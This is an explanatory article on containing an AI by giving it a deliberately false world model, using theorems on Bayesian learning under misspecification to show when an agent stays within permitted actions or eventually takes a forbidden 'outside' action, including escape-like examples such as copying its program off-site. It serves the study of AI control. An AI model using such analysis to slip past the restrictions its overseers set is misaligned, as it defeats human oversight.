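# Containing an AI with a deliberately wrong world model: what it would come to believe and do

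## The idea of containing an AI with a wrong world model

Containment, in AI safety, means keeping an artificial agent to a permitted set of actions. Engineers usually do this with external controls, such as cutting the agent's network connection, withholding passwords, or having a person review its actions before they take effect. A different proposal is to alter the agent's world model, the internal description it uses to predict the results of its actions. The designer makes that description false or incomplete in one respect, so that the agent cannot represent any gain from leaving its permitted surroundings. If the agent chooses actions by their expected results, it then has no reason to leave, even when no external control prevents it.

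The idea developed in AI safety writing in the 2010s. In a 2010 post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Jacob Cannell proposed raising AIs inside a simulated universe and predicted that they would not try to escape from a prison they did not believe in. Commenters doubted that people could keep deceiving an AI smarter than themselves. Cannell replied that containing an AI that knows about its box is a different problem from containing one that may lack the information to find out. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered an AI that behaves well because it thinks it might be in a simulation, which the EA Forum lists as "anthropic capture". In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), Yudkowsky coined the title term for an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way.

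In *Epistemic Traps*, a newer and more mathematical version of the idea, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) borrow a framework from economics. They propose "Subjective Model Engineering", which means designing what an AI is able to believe so that no belief it could reach would justify an unsafe action. They call this a necessary condition for robust alignment, which is a large claim to rest on small models. Their theorem on strategic deception, for instance, covers two actions and one uncertain probability.

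The idea is attractive partly because the designer need not get the agent's values exactly right. The opening post of *controlling AI behavior through unusual axiomatic probabilities*, a forum thread from the same decade, says that what the AI wants matters less if it believes that good behaviour serves its own interests. One commenter objected that an AI that learns a lot about the world while keeping a false belief may end up with very weird explanations of everything else. Whether it does depends on how learning works when the truth is not among the possibilities the learner can consider, a problem statisticians have studied since the 1960s.

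### Why every agent's model is incomplete

Uncontained agents can have wrong world models too. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give the basic argument in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A real agent is part of its environment, so to model the environment in every detail it would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would already be as big as the whole agent. Bayesian theory commonly assumes "realizability", meaning that the agent's initial beliefs give the true environment at least some probability, but an agent inside its environment cannot count on this.

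More computing power does not remove the difficulty. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, illustrated with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by a simple local rule. The larger computation always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. Other agents add to the difficulty. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among the environments the first one considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that guarantees that assume the true environment is among the candidates do not apply in such a world. The "big world hypothesis" of Javed and Sutton, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a more practical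 version. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can neither perceive the full state of the world nor represent the best action for every state.

There is also a limit on how much a designer can leave out of a useful agent's world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier proof that an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from the choices a capable agent makes in pursuing various goals. The error of the reconstruction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. Agents that randomise still contain such a model, though the observer recovers it less precisely. The result applies to environments in which the agent is competent, so the agent could still be ignorant of matters its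 tasks never involve. That is little help to a designer whose permitted tasks and forbidden actions depend on the same facts. For example, an agent that administers a computer network well has to know a good deal about the network.

Every real agent's model therefore omits something, and a designer who wants containment is trying to choose where the omission falls.

### How a learner with a wrong model updates

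Xu and colleagues adapt a framework from earlier work by the economists Esponda and Pouzo. Esponda and Pouzo's *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) illustrates the basic concepts with a coin. A *hypothesis* is one complete candidate description of how actions lead to outcomes. The agent only watches the coin, so here a hypothesis is just a probability of heads. The *model class* is the set of hypotheses the agent can consider. Suppose the coin is fair, but the class contains only four hypotheses, which put the probability of heads at 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The class is *misspecified* because it does not contain the true probability, 0.5.

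The agent starts with a *prior*, its probabilities over the hypotheses before it sees data; let each of the four have probability 0.25. Bayes' rule says how to revise them: multiply each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*. A single head favours the hypothesis of 0.9. A tail on the next toss more than cancels that gain and makes 0.9 the least probable of the four. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the hypothesis of 0.6 holds nearly all the probability:

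| Probability of heads | Prior | After one head | After a head and a tail | After 50 heads in 100 | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.26 | under 0.001 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.999 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.12 | under 0.001 | 0.511 |

The last column measures misfit. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-likelihood advantage per observation of the true distribution over a hypothesis. For a coin with true probability p and a hypothesis θ it is

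KL = p ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

KL divergence is zero when the hypothesis is true and positive otherwise. The difference in KL divergence between two hypotheses determines how fast the evidence comes to favour one over the other. Between 0.3 and 0.6 the difference is about 0.067 per toss, or 6.7 over 100 tosses, and e to the power 6.7 is roughly 800. This is close to the actual factor of about 790 by which 50 heads in 100 tosses favour 0.6 over 0.3. The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, on the data the agent gathers, is the *best-fit hypothesis*. A 1966 theorem by the statistician Robert Berk generalises the pattern in the table. The agent in the example ends up almost certain of something false, and more tosses will not help because the class contains no better hypothesis.

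Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian learner predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis even when none of its hypotheses is true. If it starts with four equally likely hypotheses, its total logarithmic loss can exceed that of any one of them by at most ln 4, or about 1.39, however long the sequence. But they warn that its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad and that it may fail to identify what causes what. The guarantee on prediction is also of limited use for containment, because it only compares the agent with its own best hypothesis and doesn't restrict which action that hypothesis recommends.

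Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. A designer can therefore keep the agent from adopting a belief by leaving it out of the model class, for as long as the agent goes on updating within that class.

Actions also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. A *myopic* agent maximises the immediate expected payoff. A *forward-looking* agent also values what it may learn. Take a familiar machine that pays 1 half the time, and a new one that either always pays 1 or never pays, with a prior probability of 0.4 on "always". The new machine's expected payoff is 0.4, so a myopic agent stays with the familiar one. Now let there be ten plays. Staying with the familiar machine yields 5 on average. Trying the new one once reveals which kind it is, and the agent can return to the familiar machine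 if it fails:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 6.7.

The forward-looking agent gives up 0.1 on the first play and gains 1.8 over the next nine. Such an agent may leave its permitted surroundings even though it expects the step itself to be a loss.

### The example of the inside and outside actions

A problem with two actions is enough to put the containment proposal to work. At every step the agent chooses between an *inside action*, which the designer permits, and an *outside action*, which the designer forbids but does not physically block. Each pays either 1 or 0. The inside action pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent knows this. The outside action truly pays 1 with probability 0.8, and the agent does not know that number. The designer restricts what it can believe about it, in one of two ways:

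| | Inside action | Outside action |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a payoff of 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| What the agent can believe under the *low ceiling* | 0.5 | anything from 0 to 0.3 |
| What the agent can believe under the *high ceiling* | 0.5 | anything from 0 to 0.6 |

Payoffs here measure success by the agent's own goal. The outside action really is better for the agent, and the payoffs don't include the harm that leads the designer to forbid it. If the agent's goal already counted that harm, the designer wouldn't need the false model.

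Both ceilings exclude 0.8, so both model classes are misspecified. The low ceiling keeps every model below 0.5, the value at which a myopic agent would be indifferent between the two actions, while the high ceiling allows some models above it. A designer free to choose either would presumably choose the low one. The high ceiling represents a more likely situation in practice, where the restriction is looser than intended or the agent must be able to imagine moderately good results elsewhere to do its permitted work.

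Xu and colleagues analyse a problem with the same structure. Their agent can be honest for a known payoff or deceive for an uncertain one, and its beliefs about the risk of being caught must stay within an interval. The outcome depends on whether that interval lies below, above or across the level of risk at which the agent is indifferent between honesty and deception.

The agent sees only the result of the action it takes, so as long as it stays inside, it gets no data about the outside action. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes the same of its own two-action problem, where beliefs about the action not played remain unrestricted in the long run. Once the agent goes outside, for whatever reason, it starts to be rewarded far more often than either ceiling allows it to expect.

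### What it could mean for containment to hold

"The agent stays inside" could mean that the agent never takes the outside action. It could also mean that after some step the agent always stays inside, however it behaved before. Or it could mean only that the agent rarely takes the outside action in the long run, say in under one step in a thousand.

An agent can easily meet one of these standards without meeting another. An agent that goes outside at steps 3, 8 and 20 and never again has been contained in the long run, but it has broken the rule of never going outside. An agent that goes outside at every step whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) has done so 100 times by step 10,000 and 1,000 times by step 1,000,000. The share of steps at which it goes outside falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and tends to zero, but it never stops going outside.

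A low frequency may be good enough for a mild infraction, such as opening a web page that the designer would rather keep closed. But some outside actions cannot be undone. If the agent publishes a secret, or copies its own program onto a machine that its operators do not control, one instance is as bad as a hundred. An agent that goes outside with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying inside for 10,000 steps.

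The theory mostly addresses the long run. Xu and colleagues hold that an AI is guaranteed safe only if all the actions that can persist in its behaviour are aligned, but this standard alone does not constrain what the agent does earlier. Esponda and Pouzo's framework also assumes that the same decision problem recurs each period, and an irreversible action can end that recurrence. Once the secret is out, the agent does not face the same problem again, so a proof that it would have returned to the inside action no longer applies. If one action is irreversible, a dependable containment method therefore has to meet the strictest of the standards or come with a separate argument that the early steps are safe.

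### The kinds of evidence

Theorems on learning with misspecified model classes determine exactly which beliefs an agent reaches, whether its learning converges, and which actions can persist. They hold for agents that meet their assumptions, usually Bayesian updating within a fixed class, but a trained AI system may not meet them. Formal designs for agents with false or restricted models can show that a coherent specification exists and how an agent built to it would behave, but not whether anyone can train a capable system to match it.

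Experiments on people test whether real learners keep a wrong model or drop it when it predicts badly. Experiments on language models are closer to the intended use, but experimenters control the models mostly through text. Xu and colleagues, for example, induced restricted beliefs with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. A model can follow an instruction to be pessimistic and still be able to believe other things. The incidents of 2026, in which developers wrongly told models that they were in a simulation, involved capable systems and real consequences. They are weak evidence about causes and frequencies because they are few and nobody ran them as controlled comparisons, but one clear case is enough to refute a claim that an agent will never act outside.

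## Theorems on where beliefs and actions settle

### A learner that only watches

The simplest case is a learner whose actions have no effect on its data, such as someone watching coin flips. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when a model class leaves out the truth, the posterior still becomes confined to the best-fit hypotheses as observations accumulate. There may be several of these, but if there is only one, the learner ends up certain of it, even if it fits the data poorly.

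Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short derivation for two hypotheses, A and B. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. After t independent observations,

log odds of A over B = log prior odds + the sum of t log-likelihood ratios,

where each ratio compares the probability that A gave to one observation with the probability that B gave to it. By the law of large numbers, the average of these ratios approaches KL(B) − KL(A), the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the truth. If A fits better, its odds therefore grow roughly like

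e^(t × (KL(B) − KL(A))).

The prior odds contribute only a constant, which the growing sum eventually outweighs. In Esponda and Pouzo's general version, the posterior probability of any closed set of hypotheses that contains no best-fit one shrinks exponentially in the long run. The rate is the gap between the smallest KL divergence in that set and the smallest in the whole class.

In the earlier example of the fair coin, the best-fit hypothesis, 0.6, beats its closest rival, 0.3, by 0.067 per toss, so the odds of 0.3 against 0.6 halve about every ten tosses. After 1,000 tosses, they are typically near 10⁻²⁹. Single runs vary, and about one in seven has 44 or fewer heads in the first 100 tosses, which leaves 0.3 ahead of 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, 0.3 is still ahead in fewer than one run in 2,000.

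A designer therefore restricts the AI much less by giving a hypothesis a low prior than by excluding it. If the hypothesis of 0.6 had started with a prior probability of one in a million, it would typically have overtaken 0.3 after about 200 tosses, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against it.

The learner can also grow more certain of a hypothesis while its model predicts badly. In another of Liang's examples, the learner thinks that a signal reads "a" with probability q if state A holds and with probability 1 − q if state B holds, where q is more than one half. Every signal it sees then reads "a". With q = 0.7, twenty such signals multiply the odds of A by about 23 million, although the sequence has a probability of less than one in a thousand under A. The learner becomes ever surer of A but still expects 30 per cent of future signals to read "b". Bayes'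 rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so the posterior does not show whether they all fit the data badly.

These conclusions don't require a small set of hypotheses. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to classes of models that no finite list of parameters can describe. For these classes, how fast beliefs settle near the best fit depends on how complex the class is and how much prior probability lies near that fit.

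### When the agent's actions produce the data

An agent that acts has some influence over what it learns. At each step it takes an action a and observes a result drawn from the true distribution for that action. Each hypothesis θ supplies its own predicted distribution. If σ(a) is the share of steps at which the agent takes action a, the misfit of θ is a weighted average:

K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) × KL divergence between the truth and θ for action a.

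An action the agent never takes has weight zero, so a hypothesis can be wildly wrong about it without fitting any worse.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, used this measure to describe where such an agent can come to rest. A pattern of action σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is some belief over the hypotheses that meets two conditions:

1. Every action with a positive share in σ maximises the expected payoff under that belief.
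2. The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise K(θ, σ).

The definition is deliberately circular. The agent's actions generate data, the data select its beliefs, and those beliefs must justify the same actions. Self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent is wrong only about actions it never tries, is the special case where the agent's class of models contains the true one.

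Their main result is that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The argument is simplest with finitely many actions. Suppose that from some step on the agent takes only action a*. New data from a* eventually outweigh all earlier data, so by Berk's reasoning the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the data from a*. Since the agent keeps choosing a*, it must be optimal under each posterior along the way. Expected payoffs change continuously with beliefs, so a* is still optimal in the limit, perhaps tied with another action. Both conditions of the definition therefore hold.

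This lets containment designers check whether an outside action is an equilibrium instead of simulating the whole learning process. If the action is not an equilibrium, the agent cannot settle on it permanently, whatever its prior.

The result also holds for a forward-looking agent under what economists call weak identification, which requires all the best-fit hypotheses to agree about the actions the agent is taking. A settled agent then has nothing more to learn from those actions. Another action might still teach it something, and in a problem that repeats unchanged, information never has negative value. So if the agent still prefers its settled action, that action must also be the best choice on immediate payoff alone.

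The theorem does not establish that behaviour converges, and the next section covers agents that never settle. Some equilibria also attract no agent, whatever its starting belief, although Esponda and Pouzo proved a partial converse for myopic agents whose mistakes die out over time. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends the main result to action frequencies. Under weak identification, if the share of steps on which the agent takes each action converges, the limiting shares form a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even if the agent keeps switching actions. This guarantee matches only the weakest standard of containment, which the agent that leaves at every perfect-square step would still meet because the share of steps on which it leaves falls to zero.

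### The overconfident worker

A standard example shows how an error the agent can't revise distorts a belief it can. A worker chooses an effort level a and produces

output = (ability + a) × return + noise.

The worker's true ability is 1, but the worker is certain that it is 2. The true return is 1, which the worker has to learn from output. Effort a costs a²/2, so the best effort equals what the worker believes the return to be. Someone who knew the facts would choose an effort of 1.

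At effort a, average output is 1 + a, while the worker expects 2 + a times the believed return. The return that best fits the data is therefore (1 + a)/(2 + a), which is always below 1. In equilibrium the effort has to equal this value:

a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0,

and the positive solution is a = 0.618. Effort and believed return both settle there.

To see how the worker gets there, suppose that it starts with the correct return, holds each effort level long enough to measure average output, and then refits the return to the latest data alone:

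| Effort | Output the worker expects | Average output observed | Return that best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 |
| 0.619 | 1.621 | 1.619 | 0.618 |

A Bayesian worker keeps the old data, so it moves more slowly towards the same point. It cannot consider low ability, so it attributes each shortfall in output to a poor return on effort. It then works less, which makes the mistaken belief about ability matter more and the return look even worse. Once it settles, expected and observed output agree exactly, and more data at that effort level would not expose the error. The worker earns 1.427 per step on average after the cost of effort, against 1.5 at the correct effort. Esponda and Pouzo take the example from a model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, who found that this kind of learning can leave an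 agent further from the best action than at the start.

The worker's case partly supports the forum commenter who predicted that an AI with one fixed false belief would come up with weird explanations. The error spreads to any related belief that can change to accommodate it. A designer who fixes a false belief about the outside should therefore expect it to distort beliefs that the agent needs for its permitted work. In this model, at least, less overconfidence causes less distortion. With a believed ability of 1.1 instead of 2, the worker settles at an effort of 0.951, and the distortion disappears as the overconfidence approaches zero.

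### Which equilibria attract the agent

A problem can have several equilibria, and some of them are fragile. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) identified the robust ones in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*. They call an action a *uniformly strict* equilibrium if it is the only optimal action under every belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit the data the action produces. An ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium only has to be optimal under one such belief, and other actions may be equally good.

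The matching notion of stability concerns agents that start close to the equilibrium. An action is *uniformly stable* if an agent settles on it with probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided its prior is concentrated enough on hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions about that action's results as the best-fitting ones. This must hold for every optimal policy, whether myopic or forward-looking. With finitely many actions and results, an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is uniformly strict.

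Strictness produces stability because the agent's action and beliefs reinforce each other. When its beliefs are near the best-fit hypotheses, the action beats its rivals by some fixed margin, and the value of experimenting is smaller than that margin, so the agent takes the action. The resulting data usually push its beliefs back towards the best-fit hypotheses, which keeps the action optimal. A run of unusual results can still drive the agent away for a time.

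The agent already knows what the inside action pays, so every hypothesis in its class fits the inside data equally well. Under the low ceiling on what it can believe about the outside action, the inside action is also better under every hypothesis, so staying inside is uniformly strict. Under the high ceiling, the class includes the hypothesis that the outside action pays with probability 0.6, which would make going out better. Staying inside is still an equilibrium, because a pessimistic belief can justify it, but it isn't stable. The outside action is uniformly strict because only 0.6 fits best with the data it produces, and at 0.6 the agent prefers to remain outside.

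Stability describes agents that start near an equilibrium. A stronger conclusion holds when outcomes are *subjectively exogenous*, meaning that the agent believes its actions have no effect on them. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the agent then has a positive probability of settling at each uniformly strict equilibrium, starting from any prior that excludes nothing in the class.

Suppose a program bets each day on whether a share price will rise or fall, and believes that its trades don't move the price. It considers two hypotheses, that the price rises on 30 per cent of days or on 70 per cent. In fact the price rises with probability 0.75 when the program buys and 0.25 when it sells. Always buying and always selling are both uniformly strict, since each produces the evidence that supports it. A program that is initially 90 per cent sure of the 30 per cent hypothesis starts by selling.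 But with probability 1/64 the price rises on each of the first three days, which lowers its confidence in that hypothesis to about 41 per cent. The program then switches to buying, which makes rises more likely and so produces evidence for the 70 per cent hypothesis.

If an outside action is uniformly strict for an agent of this kind, the designer can exclude it only by changing the model class, the payoffs or the environment, not by choosing a cautious prior.

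### A tiny error that decides the outcome

Small errors in a model class can have large effects, although the example of the overconfident worker might suggest otherwise. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2019) showed in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* that this can happen where learning slows down as the agent becomes more certain.

In a version with two hypotheses, an agent wants to learn its own ability, which is either 1 or 2. It chooses how much effort to put into a test and then succeeds with probability

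effort × ability + base rate.

The true base rate is 0.10, but the agent is certain it is 0.09. Effort directly lowers the agent's payoff and is useful only for learning, so an agent puts in some effort when it is unsure and almost none when it is nearly sure.

Suppose the true ability is 1. At an effort of 0.1, the agent succeeds with probability 0.20. It expects 0.19 if its ability is 1 and 0.29 if it is 2, so the evidence favors the true hypothesis. As the agent grows confident that its ability is 1, it reduces its effort. At an effort of 0.005, the success rate is 0.105, and the two predictions are 0.095 and 0.100. The false hypothesis now fits better, because the agent underestimates the base rate and attributes the extra successes to high ability. The evidence starts to favor the false hypothesis when effort falls below about 0.02, so the agent moves away from the truth as it nears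 certainty. If the true ability is 2, the hypothesis that it is 2 also fits better at low effort. Near-certainty that ability is 1 is therefore unstable whatever the truth, while near-certainty that it is 2 is stable.

A smaller error in the base rate lowers the effort at which the evidence reverses, but it doesn't prevent the reversal, because effort falls towards zero as certainty grows and eventually reaches that level. With more than two possible abilities, and with actions that vary continuously with beliefs, Frick and colleagues found that belief converges to the highest ability regardless of the true one. Convergence can be extremely slow. At an effort of 0.005, the odds take about 1,600 observations to double.

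Misreading other agents can be equally damaging. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), agents choose in sequence after seeing some of their predecessors' choices. An agent who is slightly wrong about how those choices are sampled can take a missing choice as proof that the predecessor chose action 0, when the predecessor actually chose 1. The probability of this mistake doesn't shrink over time. Learning then fails however small the error about the sampling rule, although agents would learn correctly under either the actual rule or the one they believe in if they knew which rule applied.

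A model class can therefore be close to the truth and still be unsafe. A designer also needs to know whether the agent will keep collecting informative data once it is confident. Containment tends to discourage the agent from testing what it already believes.

### Environments with memory

The theorems so far concern an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly. In many environments, however, an action changes the situation the agent faces next. For instance, an agent that administers computers changes their state with each command. The standard formal model of such environments is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

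*Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends Berk–Nash equilibrium to this setting. The two earlier conditions now apply to pairs of states and actions. A third condition, stationarity, requires that the agent's behaviour keep the share of time it spends in each state constant.

One of their examples is a task in which high effort always succeeds, while low effort is more likely to succeed after a success than after a failure. Suppose low effort succeeds with probability 0.2 after a failure and 0.9 after a success, each success is worth 1, and high effort reduces the payoff by 0.4. The best policy is high effort after a failure and low effort after a success, which earns about 0.87 per step. The agent, however, believes that past results don't matter and looks for a single success rate for low effort. If it always chooses low effort, it succeeds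 two thirds of the time and comes to believe that rate. Since two thirds exceeds the 0.6 it would net from high effort, it keeps choosing low effort and earns about 0.67 per step. Its belief exactly matches the overall average, but the true probability at each step is either 0.2 or 0.9.

Memory also weakens the theorem that links settled behaviour to equilibrium. Besides weak identification, Esponda and Pouzo need one of these further conditions:

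- The agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that the current state has no effect on the next one.
- The agent's data lead to a single set of predictions for every action in every state, including actions it doesn't take.
- The agent keeps visiting every state, and the strategy it intends to follow converges along with its observed behaviour.

A contained agent is likely to fail the last two, because containment is meant to keep it away from some states and actions.

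When all three fail, an agent can settle into behaviour that is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In the paper's counterexample, the agent can stay put for a safe payoff or take a step that may open up an investment. The investment pays only if an unknown parameter is 0, but it becomes available only if the parameter is 1. A Bayesian agent foresees that reaching the investment would prove it worthless, so it doesn't try. The equilibrium definition holds beliefs fixed when evaluating each plan, so it omits that inference and the step looks attractive. For some priors the agent therefore stays put for ever, although staying put is not an equilibrium. This happens without any misspecification, since the agent's model class contains the truth. It happens because information can have negative value when an action changes the state and the belief together.

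A complete list of equilibria may thus miss behaviour that persists, so a proof that no equilibrium includes the outside action would not by itself rule that action out. In an earlier version of the same work, *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) found that the equilibrium approach is valid for sufficiently impatient agents. For patient agents, it covers only steady states in which the agent believes it has nothing left to learn. Neither version establishes when behaviour converges.

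### The low ceiling when the agent samples the outside action

The low ceiling caps the agent's estimate for the outside action at 0.3, below the 0.5 it expects inside. An agent that chooses optimally therefore never goes outside, even if it plans ahead. Information is valuable only if it could change a later choice, and no hypothesis in the class makes the outside action better.

The agent might still sample the outside action because of random exploration in training, an operator's order or a fault. If the true probability is 0.8, the KL divergence of a hypothesis θ falls steadily as θ rises towards 0.8. The best fit in the class is therefore its upper edge, 0.3, and the agent's belief converges to that value.

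This happens quickly. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior over the range, which gives an average estimate of 0.15. The estimate rises to 0.282 after 20 outside steps with 16 payoffs, and to 0.296 after 100 steps with 80 payoffs. Successes push it toward 0.3, the highest value the agent's model class allows and the closest it can get to the truth. The agent still expects more from the inside action, so it goes back inside when the exploration or the order ends.

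The final belief moves with the ceiling, so a limit of 0.4 would lead to a belief of 0.4, and a limit of 0.6 would lead to a belief of 0.6 and keep the agent outside. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) proves a general result of this type for environments with memory. Under monotonicity conditions, shifting the set of models upwards also raises the lowest and highest best-fit models in the steady state, so a designer who loosens a restriction can predict which way beliefs will move. Ghosh also derives an upper limit on the loss from misspecification, but this is a loss in the agent's own payoff, not the harm a designer worries about.

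Under these assumptions, the agent keeps believing in the low ceiling even after seeing strong evidence against it. Even the most optimistic hypothesis in the class gives 16 or more payoffs in 20 steps a probability of about 1 in 180,000. An agent that could question its whole class of hypotheses would have strong reason to do so, but the theorems in this section assume that it can't.

### What the theorems assume, and the time before convergence

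Besides a fixed class of hypotheses and Bayesian updating, the results need technical conditions, one of which is important for design. Esponda and Pouzo require at least one hypothesis to give positive probability to everything that can happen. They show that without this condition, an equilibrium may not exist, and behaviour that settles may not be an equilibrium. A ceiling of zero violates the condition, because every hypothesis then gives a payoff from the outside action probability zero. If the agent received such a payoff, Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The theorems therefore cover an agent with a ceiling of 0.3 but not one with a ceiling of zero.

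The stability theorem assumes finitely many actions and outcomes. The results on slow learning require choices that vary continuously with beliefs, at least when the agent is nearly certain, and mostly assume finitely many hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo expect that applied work will often have to combine or adapt these methods. None of the results covers an agent that adds hypotheses over time.

The theorems also give little information about how long convergence takes. Berk's exponential rate is a long-run rate, and in the coin example the wrong hypothesis can easily be ahead after 100 observations. The rate is per observation, not per step, so an agent that goes outside once in 1,000 steps needs about 20,000 steps to collect the 20 outside results discussed above. For agents whose actions produce the data, Esponda and Pouzo use a lemma in place of Berk's theorem, and it establishes convergence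 without giving a rate. The stability theorem allows the agent to leave the stable action any finite number of times before it settles.

This matters in a variant of the running example where the outside action's true probability of reward is 0.4, so the inside action is better. The agent considers only two hypotheses about that probability, 0.35 and 0.6, and starts with a probability of 0.7 on the second. Its expected reward outside is 0.525, so it goes out at the first step. With probability 0.6 that step yields no reward, which lowers the expected reward to 0.497, and the agent goes inside permanently. Otherwise it stays out longer. Across all runs, it averages about eight outside steps before it returns. The agent settles inside with probability 1, as the long-run standard requires, but it always begins with the forbidden action.

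## Theorems on beliefs and actions that never settle

The theorems so far describe where an agent ends up if its behaviour settles. Its behaviour may never settle, for two main reasons. Two wrong hypotheses can fit the data equally well, so which one is ahead depends only on chance. Alternatively, each action can produce data that make a different action look better. In either case, an agent can stay inside for a long time and still go out again.

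### Two hypotheses that fit equally well

Suppose an observer watches a fair coin and can consider only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.25 or that it is 0.75. Both have the same KL divergence from the truth, 0.144. A head multiplies the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by 3, and a tail divides them by 3. If the two start out equally likely, the odds are always

3^(heads − tails).

The logarithm of the odds therefore moves up or down by the same amount with equal probability, so it is a random walk with no drift. Esponda and Pouzo point out, in an example that goes back to Berk's 1966 paper, that such a walk reaches arbitrarily high and low values and returns to zero infinitely often. The observer becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. This happens from any prior that gives both hypotheses some probability.

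At any moment the observer is likely to look settled. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 0.96 probability that it is more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis or the other. Reversals also become rarer over time. In about 41 per cent of long runs, one hypothesis is ahead for at least nine tenths of the time. If an agent went outside whenever 0.75 was ahead, a tester could easily see it stay inside for most of a long trial and wrongly conclude that it would remain there.

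An exact tie is a coincidence, and a small change in the coin removes it. If the true probability of heads is 0.51, the hypothesis of 0.75 fits slightly better and eventually wins, but this can take a long time. After 2,500 tosses, the worse hypothesis is still ahead in about one run in six.

### Actions that undermine themselves

Feedback can bring about a tie without any coincidence. In the earlier trading example, each trade pushed the share price in the direction of the bet. In a reversed version, each trade pushes the price the other way, so that it rises with probability 0.25 when the program buys and 0.75 when it sells. The program's two hypotheses are still that the price rises on 30 per cent of days or on 70 per cent, whatever the program does.

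When the program favours the 70 per cent hypothesis, it buys. The price then mostly falls, which favours the 30 per cent hypothesis, so the program sells. The price then mostly rises, and the program buys again. Neither always buying nor always selling is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because each produces data that justify the other. In the long run the program buys half the time, and the two hypotheses then fit the data equally well. It wins only a quarter of its bets, although it never expects to win fewer than half.

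An agent's behaviour may not settle even when its belief does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* contains a version of this problem in which the agent can consider any probability from 0 to 1. Its belief settles at 0.5, which leaves it indifferent between its two actions, but it keeps alternating between them, and each again takes up half the steps in the long run.

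### The monopolist who never settles on a price

The best-known example is a monopolist from a 1991 paper by Yaw Nyarko, which Esponda and Pouzo work through with specific numbers. At each step a seller charges either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller doesn't know this. It believes that

average sales = α − β × price,

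where the intercept α lies between 33 and 40 and the slope β between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true averages has α = 42 and β = 4, which lies outside both ranges.

Suppose the seller always charges 2. It then sees average sales of 34, and the only hypothesis in the class that fits this is α = 40, β = 3. Under that hypothesis, charging 10 would give average sales of 10 and revenue of 100, compared with 68 from charging 2. The seller would switch to 10, so always charging 2 isn't an equilibrium.

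Now suppose the seller always charges 10. Average sales are 2, so any hypothesis with α = 2 + 10β fits exactly. Within the class, β can be anything from 3.1 to 3.5. Under these hypotheses, revenue would be between 53.6 and 60 at a price of 2, compared with 20 at a price of 10. The seller would switch to 2, so always charging 10 isn't an equilibrium either. The price could only settle at an equilibrium, so it never settles.

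To find the long-run pattern, let σ be the share of steps at which the seller charges 10. The seller assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1, so a hypothesis's misfit is, apart from a constant, half its average squared error:

½(1 − σ)(34 − α + 2β)² + ½σ(2 − α + 10β)².

When σ is small, the low-price data dominate and the best-fit intercept stays at its upper limit, 40. Minimising over the slope then gives

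β = (3 + 92σ)/(1 + 24σ).

For the seller to keep using both prices, it must expect the same revenue from each:

2(α − 2β) = 10(α − 10β), or α = 12β.

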